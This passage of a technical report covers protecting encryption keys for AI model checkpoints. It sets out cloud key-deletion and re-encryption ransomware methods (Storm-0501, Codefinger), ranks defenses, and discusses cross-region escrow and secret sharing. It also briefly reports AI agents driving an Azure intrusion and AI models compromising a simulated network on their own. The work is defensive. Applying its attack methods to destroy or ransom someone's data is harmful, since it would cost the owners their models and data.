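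If a developer saves every checkpoint under a temporary key and promotes only those that turn out to matter, somebody may forget to promote one before its key expires. The developer can catch this with a scheduled review before each deletion request, comparing the inventory with the list of released models and legal holds. If a checkpoint's status is still unclear on that date, the developer should postpone the deletion, because the checkpoint cannot be recovered once its key is gone.

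## Stopping attackers who delete or replace keys

An attacker can destroy a key with the same requests that someone could send by mistake. An attacker can also leave the owner's key intact and re-encrypt the checkpoints under a key the owner cannot use. The two attacks need different access, and a control that stops one may not stop the other.

### What each attack needs

To destroy the existing key, an attacker needs permissions on that key but not on the storage. One request affects every checkpoint encrypted under the key, and the attacker doesn't have to move any data. However, the deletion window slows the attack, and Mogull (2026) points out in *AWS Ends SSE-C Encryption, and a Ransomware Vector* that deletion requests are hard to hide.

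Re-encryption usually requires only read and write access to the storage, which any job that saves and restores checkpoints already has. The attacker has to rewrite every file, which would take about 18 hours for the archive in the retirement example. If the storage keeps old versions, the attacker has to remove those too. Whether anyone can reverse the damage depends on who holds the new key.

| Attack | Access it takes | Can anyone reverse it? | Controls that stop it |
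|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the owner's existing key | Deletion rights over the key | Yes, until the deletion window ends | Separate key administrators; purge protection |
| Re-encrypting with a key that the provider uses but never stores | Read and write access to the storage | Only the attacker | Locked copies; a ban on such keys |
| Re-encrypting under a key in the attacker's own cloud account | Read and write access, or control of the storage settings | Only the attacker, unless the provider steps in | Locked copies; limits on which keys may encrypt the storage |
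| Re-encrypting under a new key in the owner's account, then deleting that key | Administrator rights over both storage and keys | Yes, until the deletion window ends | Locked copies; separate administrators; purge protection |
| Encrypting the files with the attacker's own software and uploading the result | Read and write access to the storage | Only the attacker | Locked copies |

The owner of a file can recover from any form of re-encryption by restoring an intact earlier version, which doesn't require the attacker's key. But the earlier version is useless if decrypting it requires a key that the attacker destroyed.

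### Storm-0501: a key deletion that failed

In August 2025, Microsoft described a cloud attack by the extortion group Storm-0501 on a large enterprise with many subsidiaries. The attackers deleted large amounts of data and also deleted a key. The attack was not specific to AI and is not known to have involved model weights.

The attackers already controlled part of the company's internal network. They tried to sign in to its Microsoft cloud as several privileged users, but multifactor login and other access rules stopped them. In another part of the company, they found an account used by software rather than a person, which had the global administrator role and no second login factor. They reset its password and registered a second factor of their own. After signing in, they made themselves owners of all the Azure subscriptions they could reach.

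The attackers copied the company's stored data to their own systems, then deleted storage accounts, disk snapshots and backup containers in bulk. Some deletions failed because of resource locks, which block deletion, and immutability policies, which stop anyone from changing or deleting stored files. They removed several locks and policies and continued deleting. For storage that was still protected, they created a new key, encrypted data with it and deleted the key. They then demanded a ransom over Microsoft Teams.

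The last technical step failed because Azure keeps a deleted key recoverable for 90 days by default. Azure also turns on purge protection for any vault whose keys encrypt Azure Storage, according to Datadog's *Holding blobs for ransom* (2026), so the attackers could not have permanently deleted the key during that period.

The encryption may not have affected much data because, as Datadog points out, the Azure feature the attackers used applies only to newly written files. To encrypt existing files, they would have had to write new copies and delete the originals, and an immutability policy still in force should have prevented the deletion. Azure lets an administrator remove such a policy until someone locks it, which may explain why only some policies survived.

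The key step was thus the weakest part of the attack and deleting data the strongest. A recovered key is no use if the storage accounts and their backups are gone. In all the group's Azure attacks that Microsoft investigated, the attackers mainly tried to delete as many storage accounts as possible. An operator who perfectly protects a wrapping key but keeps every copy of the checkpoints under one administrator is still exposed to the easier attack of deleting the checkpoints themselves.

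*Storm-3168* (Weizman and Mudi, 2026) describes an Azure attack, driven by AI agents, that used compromised service principals, the identities that software uses to sign in. The intrusion lasted 18 hours, and the attackers deleted most of the storage accounts they targeted (The Hacker News, *JADEPUFFER-Linked Attackers Used Compromised Service Principals to Delete Azure Resources*, 2026). Training jobs use the same kind of identity, which multifactor login does not protect because software cannot answer a login prompt. After an attack this fast, a team that reads its alarms the next working day could still cancel the deletion of an AWS key, but the checkpoints themselves might already be gone.

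Breaking into a hardened network has also become cheaper. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests in which the two OpenAI models compromised a simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The quickest GPT-6.2 Astra run cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). However, the models' safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start.

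### Codefinger: a key that nobody else ever held

Halcyon's *Abusing AWS Native Services* (13 January 2025) describes attacks on two companies by a group Halcyon named Codefinger. Both victims were software developers whose systems were built on AWS, according to The Record's *‘Codefinger’ hackers encrypting Amazon cloud storage buckets*.

The attackers used leaked AWS login credentials with permission to read and write files in S3. They had S3 re-encrypt the files using an option, available since 2014, where the customer supplies a key with each request. S3 discards the key after using it, and AWS's logs keep only a fingerprint that cannot decrypt the files, so neither the victims nor AWS could recover them. The attackers also marked the files for deletion within seven days, and their ransom note warned the victims not to change any permissions.

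Codefinger needed no rights over any key in the KMS, so a developer with flawless deletion windows and key policies could still have lost every checkpoint that the attackers could overwrite with stolen credentials.

The known damage was small. Halcyon knew of two victims, and Mogull wrote a year later that the technique had not been widespread. AWS evidently saw more attempts than that. Its *Preventing unintended encryption of Amazon S3 objects* reports a rise in this kind of re-encryption across customers and says automatic defenses had stopped a high percentage of attempts, but gives no totals. It also warns that AWS cannot reliably distinguish a thief with valid credentials from the customer, and traces the problem to long-lived login credentials. Training jobs can use temporary credentials, which limit how long a leaked one is useful.

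AWS later turned the option off for most customers. On 19 November 2025, it added a setting that blocks the option on individual buckets (AWS, *Amazon S3 adds new bucket-level setting to standardize encryption types*, 2025). It began applying the block by default on 6 April 2026 (AWS, *Amazon S3 starts rolling out new security best practice*, 2026) and finished in 37 regions that month.

AWS's *Default SSE-C setting for new buckets FAQ* describes gaps in the change. If an account already held any file encrypted with a customer-supplied key, AWS did not change any of that account's existing buckets. One forgotten test file could therefore leave every older checkpoint bucket in the account open to Codefinger's method. New buckets in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates still accept customer-supplied keys. Elsewhere, anyone with permission to change a bucket's encryption settings can allow these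 keys again.

Azure has a similar option, which it still fully supported in June 2026, according to Datadog. Azure's storage logs don't distinguish uploads with customer-supplied keys from ordinary uploads, so an operator can't set an alarm for the use of such keys. Datadog knew of no public report of attackers using the option on Azure.

### Which attacks have happened

Trend Micro's *Breaking Down S3 Ransomware* (November 2025) covers five ways to hold S3 data for ransom, and Datadog's survey covers four for Azure data. Together they distinguish attacks that criminals have carried out from those that researchers have only described or demonstrated.

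| Method | Cloud | Seen in a real attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Re-encrypting with a customer-supplied key | AWS | Yes, by Codefinger |
| Stealing the data and deleting the originals | AWS | Yes, by a group called Bling Libra in 2024 |
| Re-encrypting under an ordinary key in the attacker's account | AWS | No; researchers published a demonstration in 2019 |
| Re-encrypting under a key with imported material | AWS | No |
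| Re-encrypting under a key in an external key store | AWS | No; researchers published a demonstration in 2024 |
| Encrypting files with the attacker's own software | Azure | Yes, by the BlackCat group in 2023 |
| Re-encrypting under a new key in the victim's account | Azure | Yes, by Storm-0501 |
| Re-encrypting with a customer-supplied key | Azure | No |
| Replacing the wrapping key for a whole storage account | Azure | No |

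Trend Micro thinks attackers are unlikely to use an ordinary key in their own account, because AWS waits at least seven days before deleting one, giving its support staff a chance to intervene and recover the key. Imported and external keys would remove that chance, which is a reason to block them before attackers use them.

Neither survey includes the deletion of a key that the victim already uses. That is weak evidence that checkpoint keys are safe, because both surveys are about ransomware, and an extortionist needs to be able to restore the victim's data in exchange for payment. That becomes impossible once the deletion window ends and the key is destroyed. A competitor, a hostile state or an angry employee who only wants to destroy a model doesn't need the data to be recoverable. Elastic lists further motives for attacking keys, including sabotaging recovery and destroying evidence after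 a theft.

### Defenses in order of value

Recorded Future's *2025 Cloud Threat Hunting and Defense Landscape* (2026) recommends most of the measures below but does not rank them. This section ranks highest the measures that would have limited the damage in the most known attacks.

#### Locked copies in a separate account

The most valuable defense is a copy of each important checkpoint in a second account, with different administrators and a lock that prevents anyone from deleting or overwriting the copy before a set date. S3's version of this lock is Object Lock. In compliance mode, nobody can shorten the lock, not even the account's root user. In governance mode, anyone with a special permission can remove it, including an intruder who obtains that permission.

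If an attacker overwrites the original checkpoint and automatic replication copies the damaged file to the second account, the file arrives there as a new version and the locked version stays readable. S3's expiry rules cannot remove a locked version early either. On unlocked storage, anyone who can change those rules can use them to delete checkpoints, so permission to change them needs the same restrictions as permission to delete.

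The lock does not protect the key, so the copy also needs its own wrapping key, controlled by people who cannot delete the original's key.

Locking every save is usually unnecessary. Suppose a cluster the size of Lablup's, with 504 GPUs at $5 an hour each, saves 1.3 TB every 2.2 hours. It keeps locked copies for 30 days, and storing them costs an assumed $20 per terabyte per month. Suppose also that an attack at a random time destroys everything except the locked copies.

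| What the cluster locks | Data under lock | Storage cost per month | Average training lost in an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every save | 425 TB | $8,500 | 1.1 hours, or about $2,800 |
| One save a day | 39 TB | $780 | 12 hours, or about $30,000 |

Locking every save costs about $7,700 more a month and reduces the loss from an attack by about $27,500, so it pays for itself only if the chance of a successful attack in a given month is above 28%. A daily locked copy is enough for most runs, but released models and anything else worth keeping need a much longer lock.

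Like a deletion window, the lock must last longer than it takes to notice the attack and respond. Thirty days suits a live run because it reads its checkpoints often. Damage to an archive that is read once a year could go unnoticed until every lock had expired. A long compliance lock can conflict with a promise to erase a checkpoint, although the owner can still make the locked files unreadable by destroying their key.

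#### Limits on which keys may encrypt the storage

An AWS customer can set an organization-wide rule that denies uploads encrypted with customer-supplied keys. This rule is stronger than AWS's new default because it still applies if somebody turns the option back on for a single bucket. Trend Micro suggests a second rule that blocks the use of imported and external keys through S3. A stricter approach allows wrapping keys only from the organization's own key account, which also rules out ordinary keys in an attacker's account. For Azure, Recorded Future recommends a policy that lets storage accounts use keys only from approved vaults.

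A developer who protects checkpoints with imported keys or an external key store should not copy Trend Micro's second rule unchanged. That rule denies decryption as well as data key creation, so it would block every restore of those checkpoints until somebody lifted it.

These limits rank below locked copies because they do not prevent deletion. They also do not stop the method BlackCat used in 2023, when its members downloaded files in bulk, encrypted them with their own software and uploaded the results over the originals. The storage service receives those files as ordinary uploads and can encrypt them again under an approved key without breaking any rule.

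#### Separate administrators, then purge protection

Nobody who can delete checkpoints should also be able to delete the key that wraps them or change that key's policy. An intruder who takes over a storage administrator's account can then damage files but not the key needed to decrypt the locked copies. Recorded Future likewise advises separating the people who run production storage from those who can restore or delete backups.

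Separating the roles does not stop an attacker who controls an account that can assign them. Storm-0501, for example, took over an account that could give itself any role in Azure. Accounts with that power need a registered second login factor, and software should not run under them. Recorded Future also recommends that a second person approve any use of the global administrator's power to take over Azure resources, and that the access expire after a short time.

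Purge protection comes next because it only stops people from ending the deletion window early. It is still worth turning on for every Azure vault that does not get it automatically, since this takes a single setting.

#### Alarms sent outside the affected account

Alarms rank last because they prevent nothing by themselves. The operator of an encrypted archive should have an alarm for each of these events:

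- somebody disables a wrapping key, schedules its deletion or deletes its imported material
- somebody changes a key's policy or gives a new identity rights over it
- somebody changes a bucket's encryption settings, versioning or expiry rules
- somebody removes a resource lock or an immutability policy
- a storage account starts using a key from an unfamiliar account
- somebody creates a key, uses it and deletes it within a short time
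- an identity overwrites or deletes far more checkpoints than usual

Elastic's published rule covers only part of the first item, the disabling and scheduled deletion of AWS keys. It detects only successful requests, so it does not alert when an organization-wide policy blocks an intruder's attempt. A blocked attempt on a checkpoint key should also trigger an alert, because it is one of the best early warnings. Storm-0501's first round of deletions produced errors from blocked attempts like these.

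False alarms are a problem because teams also disable and delete keys during planned retirements and when they take down temporary systems. Elastic suggests exceptions for particular identities, environments or automation roles. Exempting a role is risky because an intruder who steals its credentials could delete any key the role controls without setting off the alarm. A safer exception covers one named key for the dates of its planned retirement.

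The logs and alarms need to go to an account that the checkpoint account's administrators cannot change. An intruder may switch off logging first. The security team can detect this by making a harmless test request every hour and raising an alarm if its log entry does not arrive.

### What a full administrator can still defeat

Recorded Future found that attackers used valid accounts or credentials in every 2025 case where they got past the edge of a cloud environment. The damage they can do depends on what those accounts or credentials let them control. The table assumes that checkpoints, keys and locked copies are in separate AWS accounts within one organization.

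| Control | Full administrator of the checkpoint account | Full administrator of the whole organization |
|---|---|---|
| Locked copies in another account | Cannot reach them | Cannot delete the locked versions, but can destroy their key or close the account |
| Limits on which keys may encrypt the storage | Cannot change them | Can remove them |
| Separate key administrators | Cannot delete keys in the key account | Can take over both roles |
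| Deletion window | Cannot shorten it below the provider's minimum | Cannot shorten it either, but can stop others from cancelling |
| Alarms in a separate security account | Can stop some logs at their source | Can silence them, unless they also go outside the organization |

An attacker with authority over the whole organization could schedule the deletion of every wrapping key, then remove everyone else's right to cancel. The keys would still exist for at least a week, but the owner can use that time only by regaining control. The owner should arrange in advance how to prove its identity to the provider if its administrator accounts stop working.

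On Azure, an attacker with global administrator rights could also make the storage depend on a key in a tenant they control (a separate Microsoft customer environment). If the attacker then deleted the key, Azure would keep it recoverable, but only the attacker could restore it. Datadog found no public reports of anyone doing this.

Nothing in the table stops a full administrator from copying the weights, because that person can grant themselves permission to decrypt them. Protecting against such an attacker requires a copy outside the organization, under separate logins, and a means of decryption kept offline. However, someone could also steal the model from that copy.

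## Backing up and escrowing keys across regions without widening exposure

Adding a second way to decrypt a checkpoint reduces the risk of losing it but increases the risk of theft. The size of each risk depends on where the developer keeps the second key, who can use it, and whether the developer could lose both keys in a single event. The loss of a cloud region could be such an event. In 2026, AWS lost one region completely and much of another.

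### The damage to AWS in the UAE and Bahrain

AWS divides each region into zones, groups of data centers meant to fail separately. At about 12:30 UTC on 1 March 2026, objects struck one of the three zones in the UAE and started a fire, and the fire department cut the power. S3 kept working because AWS designed it to survive the loss of one zone. About 18 hours later, AWS confirmed that a second zone had lost power, and by then S3 was failing many requests. AWS's status log, *Elevated API issues and Launch Failures* (2026), attributes the damage to drone strikes. Two hit facilities in the UAE directly, and one landed close enough to a facility in Bahrain to disable a zone there.

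By 3 March, customers in the UAE could save new files to S3 and read them back, but reads of older files still often failed. A training run there might have been able to save a new checkpoint but not resume from its last one.

The Bahrain region failed more slowly. MongoDB runs a hosted database service on AWS, and its *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) records the failure from a customer's perspective. On 2 March, backups in Bahrain were still expected to work, and MongoDB advised its customers to copy snapshots to another region. By 26 March, they could no longer modify their databases in Bahrain. On 1 April, MongoDB told them that data held only in Bahrain had no recovery option. AWS reached the same conclusion on 15 September for everything held only in Bahrain or only in the UAE zone that was hit first.

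Customers in Bahrain therefore had a little over three weeks to get their data out. At an assumed 1 GB per second, copying out the 650 TB archive in the retirement example would have taken seven and a half days.

It is unclear what happened to the encryption keys. AWS lists KMS and CloudHSM in both regions at the most serious status in its log, along with nearly every other service. IsDown's *Increased Connectivity Issues and API Error Rates* (2026), a copy of an early notice, includes both services in its Bahrain list on 2 March, when only one zone was down. But AWS gives no error rates and dates KMS's status in the UAE to the first minute of the incident, so the log doesn't show when either service began to fail, or how badly.

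AWS does not mention customers' keys. A wrapping key that existed only in Bahrain is probably among the "resources" to which AWS says it cannot restore access, so its owner should plan without it. The strikes may not have destroyed the key, because AWS stores several encrypted copies of every key and has not said what happened to them. In the UAE, AWS was still trying in September to recover regional resources, which may include keys.

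#### Copies that leave their key behind

Files copied out of a failing region may still depend on that region's keys. When a storage service copies encrypted data to another region, it normally decrypts the data with the old key and encrypts it again with a key in the destination. This process can fail visibly, and AWS's *How do I troubleshoot errors when I copy encrypted Amazon EBS snapshots* lists an unreachable source key and a missing destination key among the causes.

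Files that a developer encrypted before upload are more dangerous because the storage service copies them as ordinary bytes, without calling any key service. The copy succeeds, but only the wrapping key in the old region can decrypt each file's data key. The retirement example included 60 such checkpoints. A team could have moved all 78 TB of them from Bahrain to Frankfurt in March and found in April that it could not decrypt any.

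It is also risky to wait until something goes wrong before copying data to another region. *AWS Bahrain (me-south-1) Outage*, a question on AWS's support forum, describes a customer who could see disks in the console but could not take snapshots or copy data to another region. A key-service outage would have blocked encrypted copies in the same way, though the customer did not know the cause, so the post is not evidence of a key failure.

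*War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) describes government agencies, banks and hospitals that had to wait out the disruption because the law required their data to stay in the country. A developer under such a rule could keep a key backup in the same country but away from the cloud provider's buildings, for example in a bank vault. The regulator would have to decide whether encrypted checkpoints may go abroad while their keys stay in the country.

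### Five designs compared

NIST's general guidance on keys, SP 800-57 Part 1 (Revision 5, 2020), accepts backups of keys that encrypt stored data or wrap other keys. It generally advises against backing up private signature keys, because a second copy casts doubt on who signed. A developer who signs checkpoints to detect tampering should use a separate key for signing and leave it out of the backups. If the signing key is lost, the developer can make another and sign the files again.

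For the keys that do need a backup, there are five common designs.

| Design | What it survives | Who can decrypt | New target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Region key | Loss of one region | Anyone allowed by the policy on any copy | The copy with the weakest policy |
| Two independent wrapping keys for the same data key | Loss of either key, with its region, account or provider if the other key shares none of these | Anyone who can use either key | The second key and its administrators |
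| HSM backup in another region | Loss of the HSM cluster or its region | Anyone who can restore the backup and log in to the restored HSM | The backup and the user accounts inside it |
| Data keys also wrapped to an offline escrow public key | Loss of every cloud key | Whoever holds the private key | The private key, and the public key in the training software |
| Key split among custodians | Loss of some shares, as long as a quorum survives | Any quorum of custodians | The custodians, and the machine where they combine their shares |

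A developer can combine these designs. Splitting, in particular, is usually a way to protect the private key of an escrow pair.

#### Multi-Region keys

A multi-Region key is the easiest of the five to set up on AWS. AWS presents it as a disaster recovery tool because a backup region can decrypt its copies of the data while the main region is down. The developer has to choose this type when creating the key, since AWS cannot convert an existing single-Region key. Older checkpoints have to be re-wrapped under the new key to benefit.

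The developer manages each copy separately, including its policy and whether it is enabled, so the other copies still work if somebody disables one by mistake. After a theft, however, disabling the primary does not stop the thief from using the replica. According to AWS, investigators also have to combine logs from several regions to see everything done with the key, and it becomes harder to show that data can be decrypted in only one country.

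A multi-Region key adds little for checkpoints that S3 encrypts, because S3 replication re-encrypts each file under a key in the destination region, whatever type of key protected the original. Multi-Region keys mainly suit developers who encrypt in their own software, because they can then decrypt a copied file in the second region without changing it. Someone with deletion rights in both regions can still destroy every copy.

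On Google Cloud, which has no replicas of this kind, a customer creates the key in a location that spans several regions, such as Iowa and South Carolina or the whole United States. Google Cloud recommends this over building a custom system to replicate keys. But a key's location has to match that of the resource it protects, so the checkpoint bucket has to span regions too. Google stores its own backups of a single-region key in that same region, so they don't protect the key if the region is lost.

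#### Two independent wrapping keys

With two wrapping keys, each key service encrypts its own copy of the data key, and either wrapping key can open the checkpoint. If each wrapping key has the 0.1% chance of loss assumed in the first section, and the losses are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.0001%. But the chance that a thief can use at least one of them roughly doubles.

The second key should at least be in a different account. If the weights are worth keeping, it should be in a different organization or with another provider. Two keys under one administrator protect against a regional outage but not against that administrator's mistakes or the theft of their password.

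The checkpoint writer also needs a rule for saving when the second service is down. If it refused to save, an outage of either service would interrupt the run. It is better to save with one encrypted data key and queue the other, as long as somebody checks the queue. Otherwise a broken connection to the second service could leave months of checkpoints dependent on one key, and nobody might notice until that key failed.

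### HSM backups, and HSMs that erase themselves

A developer who stores wrapping keys in dedicated HSMs is responsible for copying the backups to another region. AWS CloudHSM backs up each cluster, including its keys and user accounts, at least once a day in a form that only another AWS HSM can load. The backups stay in the cluster's region unless the customer copies them elsewhere. In Bahrain, where CloudHSM failed along with the region's other services, a backup stored only in that region would have been as hard to reach as the cluster.

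A daily backup does not contain keys created after it was made. If the developer creates a wrapping key in the morning and immediately starts saving checkpoints under it, losing the region that afternoon would make those checkpoints unreadable. The developer can avoid this by making a new backup and copying it to another region before using the key.

Anyone who restores a CloudHSM backup also needs the usernames and passwords that were valid when AWS made it. An administrator who has since left the company may still have a working account on the restored cluster. An attacker with access to old backups may find that account easier to steal than a current one.

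Restoring a CloudHSM cluster in another region is most useful to developers whose software calls the HSM directly. Developers who use CloudHSM as a key store behind AWS KMS also need the original KMS key, which exists only in its own region.

Azure Managed HSM makes the customer hold part of the recovery material. To activate the HSM, the customer supplies at least three public keys and chooses how many of the matching private keys, at least two, will be required for recovery. Azure then produces an encrypted file called the security domain, which can be opened only with that many of the private keys. The customer must load this file into a replacement HSM before restoring the old HSM's backups.

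Recovery requires a backup, the security domain and a quorum of private keys, and Microsoft cannot supply a missing security domain or private key. Storing the security domain on a disk encrypted by the same HSM would create a circular dependency like the one at Google in 2012. Keeping the private keys in a vault whose credentials that HSM protects would create the same problem.

Backups matter more for HSMs than for most hardware, because many HSMs erase their keys when they detect an attack. Opening the case can trigger this, as can abnormal temperature or voltage on some models. An HSM can therefore lose its keys during a botched repair or a move out of a damaged building.

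Failed logins can have the same effect. By default, HSMs in Thales's Luna range erase themselves after three consecutive failed logins as the security officer, the HSM's top administrator. Other HSMs only lock the account. On a model that erases itself, an intruder without the password can destroy every key by guessing wrong three times. An honest employee could do the same by trying this year's password on a restored backup from last year. Operators should find out how their model responds and limit who can reach its login.

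### Why a saved copy of the wrapping key may not open anything

If a developer generates a wrapping key, imports it into AWS and keeps a copy in a safe, that copy is not a complete backup.

AWS binds each symmetric ciphertext to metadata unique to the original key object, so a new key object with the same key material cannot decrypt the old data keys. AWS calls this a security feature, but it means that a saved copy of the key material helps only while the original key object exists.

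Google Cloud lets customers re-import a destroyed key if they had originally imported it. Destroying a key version there erases the key material, but the version itself cannot be deleted, so customers can put the material back into it. AWS, by contrast, deletes the key object and its metadata along with the material. Re-importing would probably not help if the whole region were lost, because the emptied version is in that region too.

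| What the developer saved | After the key is destroyed on AWS | After the key is destroyed on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the provider generated the key | Unrecoverable | Unrecoverable |
| Imported symmetric wrapping key | Not enough by itself | Works after re-import, if its region survives |
| Imported private key of an RSA pair | Works in a new AWS key or outside AWS | Works after re-import, if its region survives |
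| The data key itself | Works anywhere | Works anywhere |

The data key is the safest thing to escrow, because it decrypts the checkpoint's bytes directly and does not depend on how any provider formats a wrapped key. To recover the checkpoint, the developer needs only the encrypted file, the data key, and software that can read the file format.

However, developers cannot escrow the data keys of checkpoints that S3 encrypts, because S3 never gives customers those keys. A developer who relies on S3's encryption needs a separate copy of each important checkpoint, encrypted in the developer's own software.

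RSA keys offer a compromise on AWS. RSA encrypts with a public key and decrypts with a private key, and AWS's RSA ciphertexts follow the ordinary standard, so they aren't tied to one key object. A developer can generate the pair offline, import it into KMS for everyday use and lock away a copy of the private key. KMS then checks permissions and logs each decryption it performs. If the KMS key disappears, the developer can still decrypt the data keys with the locked copy. Anyone who steals that copy can also decrypt them, and AWS's logs won't record it.

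### Escrowing data keys with an offline key pair

Public-key encryption lets a training run add to the escrow without being able to read from it. The developer would set it up like this:

1. On a computer that has never been on a network, trusted staff generate a key pair. The private key goes to the custodians and the public key into the checkpoint software.
2. At each save, the software gets a data key from the key service and encrypts the checkpoint with it, as usual.
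3. The software also encrypts the data key with the escrow public key, and stores the result beside the copy that the key service encrypted.
4. Normal restores use the key service, and the custodians do nothing.
5. If the key service or its key is gone, the custodians take the encrypted data key to the offline computer, decrypt it there, and release only that data key.

Escrowed keys need little storage. With a 4,096-bit RSA key, each escrowed data key takes up 512 bytes, so the keys for Lablup's 523 saves would take about 270 KB at one per save. With a separate data key for each of 204 files per save, the total would be about 55 MB. The developer can copy the escrowed keys to several places, because they are useless without the private key.

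Step 3 does not require a network connection, so it works during an outage. An intruder who takes over the training machines cannot use the escrow to read old checkpoints. In this respect the design adds less exposure than a second cloud wrapping key, which some running system must be able to use.

The public key needs protection too, though it is not secret. An intruder who replaces it with their own can decrypt any later checkpoint they manage to copy, while the real custodians can decrypt none of them. The run would still save and restore checkpoints normally through the key service. The software should therefore check the public key against a fingerprint stored outside the training account and reject any key that does not match.

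One private key that opens everything is an attractive target. Using a new key pair for each model or each year limits what a thief can open, but gives the custodians more keys to look after. Releasing single data keys in step 5, instead of bringing the private key online, limits the exposure from each emergency. Weights that must stay secret for decades need a quantum-resistant algorithm in place of RSA, because someone could copy the escrow file now and open it if large quantum computers arrive. NIST standardized one such algorithm, ML-KEM, in 2024.

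For temporary checkpoints, a second wrapping key in another region is probably enough, and it restores a run faster than assembling the custodians of an offline escrow. For released models and anything else a developer has promised to keep, the offline escrow is worth the extra work because it is the only design here that survives the loss of every cloud account. However, escrow makes it harder to claim later that a checkpoint has been erased.

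### Choosing a quorum

If the private key has only one holder, a single accident can lose it, but every additional full copy gives a thief another copy to steal. Secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, can reduce both risks. It divides a key into *n* shares so that any *k* of them rebuild it and fewer than *k* reveal nothing about it.

For *k* = 2, the key can be pictured as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Each custodian gets a different point on the line, away from that axis. Two points determine the line and therefore the key, but lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height, so one custodian alone knows nothing about the key. For *k* = 3, the line becomes a parabola, which takes three points to determine, and the pattern continues for larger *k*.

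Suppose that in a given year each share has a 5% chance of being lost and a 1% chance of falling into a thief's hands, independently of the others. The developer loses the key if more than *n* − *k* shares are lost. The thief gets it by collecting at least *k*. For a 2-of-3 split, the two chances are

loss = 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.73%

exposure = 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

The same method gives the other rows below. The 5% and 1% are invented, so only the comparison matters.

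| Arrangement | Chance of losing the key | Chance that a thief gets it |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 5% | 1% |
| Two full copies | 0.25% | 2% |
| 3-of-3 | 14.3% | 0.0001% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 0.03% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.001% |

A 3-of-3 split, which requires every share to recover the key, gives the best protection against theft but is nearly three times as likely to lose the key as keeping a single copy. It is a better choice than 2-of-3 only if the developer considers a theft more than about 450 times as bad as a loss, and better than 3-of-5 only if the developer considers a theft more than about 16,000 times as bad.

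A 3-of-5 split does better on both measures than two full copies or a 2-of-3 split, but the developer has to find five reliable people and bring three of them together in an emergency.

These chances are for one year, and they stay that low only if somebody checks the shares. If custodians confirm every year that they still have their shares, and the developer replaces any that are missing, a 3-of-5 key has about a 1.2% chance of being lost over ten years. If nobody checks, each share has a 40% chance of being lost in that time, and the key's chance of being lost rises to 32%. When a custodian leaves or loses a share, the remaining custodians should rebuild the key offline, split it into new shares and destroy the old ones, because enough of the old shares together could still rebuild the key.

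### When shares fail together

The table assumes that shares fail independently, which is rarely quite true. The chance of losing the key is at least the chance that a single event destroys so many shares that the key can't be rebuilt. Similarly, when many copies of a checkpoint depend on one wrapping key, the chance of losing them all is at least the chance of losing that key.

Suppose three of the five shares are in safes in one office building, which has a 1% chance of burning down in a year. The chance of losing the key rises from 0.12% to 1.1%. Now suppose one administrator manages the laptops on which three custodians keep their shares, and has a 1% chance of being hacked. The chance of theft rises from 0.001% to about 1%, although there are still five custodians and a quorum of three. Buying every smart card from one vendor has a similar effect, since a single flaw could break or expose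 all five.

No building, vendor or administrator should control more than *n* − *k* shares, because its failure could then make the key unrecoverable, or more than *k* − 1, because its compromise could then expose the key.

| Split | Most shares that one building, vendor or administrator may control |
|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | None, because losing any share loses the key |
| 2-of-3 | 1 |
| 3-of-5 | 2 |

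A 3-of-5 split therefore needs at least three buildings, and more are better. If a fire destroys a building that holds two shares, the other three must all work, so the chance of failure is 14.3%, as in the 3-of-3 case. With one share in each of five buildings, the same fire leaves four shares, any three of which are enough, and the chance of failure is 1.4%.

The strikes in March show how far apart the regions holding copies of a key may have to be. AWS keeps its zones separate so that a fire or power cut in one does not reach another, but the same conflict disabled two zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain in less than a day. AWS's log eventually listed both regions at its worst status. A developer with a multi-Region key in the UAE and its only replica in Bahrain would have followed the usual advice to use two regions and might still have lost access to both copies. The second copy needs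 to be in a region that is on a different power grid and unlikely to be hit by the same war or earthquake.

Custodians on different continents are unlikely to lose their shares in the same disaster, but they may be unable to travel when the developer needs their shares. If they agree with the developer in advance on a secure way to send the shares, nobody has to devise one during the emergency.

### How three organizations guard keys they cannot afford to lose

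#### The IACR's election

After voting closed in November 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main scholarly society for cryptographers, could not decrypt the result of its own election because one trustee had irretrievably lost their private key. Members had voted through a system that encrypts the ballots, and three trustees each held part of the key needed to decrypt the result. The system required all three parts (a 3-of-3 quorum) so that no two trustees could collude to decrypt it.

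The IACR held the election again and lowered the threshold to two of three. By the figures above, that change cuts the chance of losing the result by a factor of 20 and makes collusion or theft about 300 times as likely, though still very rare. The trustees were experts and the failure was still an ordinary human mistake, so expertise does not justify assuming a share loss rate near zero. The IACR could repeat its vote, but a developer who lost the only key to a set of weights could at best pay to train the model again, and would not get exactly the same model.

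#### The internet's root key

The key at the top of the internet's domain name security system lets computers check that address records are genuine. ICANN, which coordinates domain names, has kept it in HSMs at two sites, in California and Virginia. Under the arrangement in use since 2010, each site has seven officers from outside ICANN's staff, and at least three must take part before anyone can use the key. Another seven people, in different countries, hold shares of the key that encrypts the backups, and five of them must take part in a recovery.

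With the same invented probabilities, a 5-of-7 split has a 0.38% chance of loss and a negligible chance of theft. Loss is three times as likely as with 3-of-5, but that is reasonable for ICANN, which would need this backup only if the HSMs at both sites were gone. A checkpoint escrow with no second site should have a lower threshold.

ICANN has twice had trouble reaching its signing keys, though it did not lose them. In February 2020 the lock on a safe in California failed, and ICANN delayed a planned signing by several days while a locksmith drilled the safe open. Two months later the pandemic kept officers from traveling, so some of them sent staff the keys to their safe-deposit boxes, and ICANN signed enough material for nine months instead of the usual three. Neither problem affected internet users, because ICANN signs well ahead of need. A stopped training run has no such reserve, so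 a developer should not count on custodians to restart it quickly.

#### Google's root key

According to Google's published account of its encryption, the company keeps the root key above its internal key service in the memory of machines around the world. When one restarts, it gets the key from another. In case they all go down at once, Google also keeps offline copies on secure hardware in safes at separate locations, and fewer than 20 employees can get to these copies.

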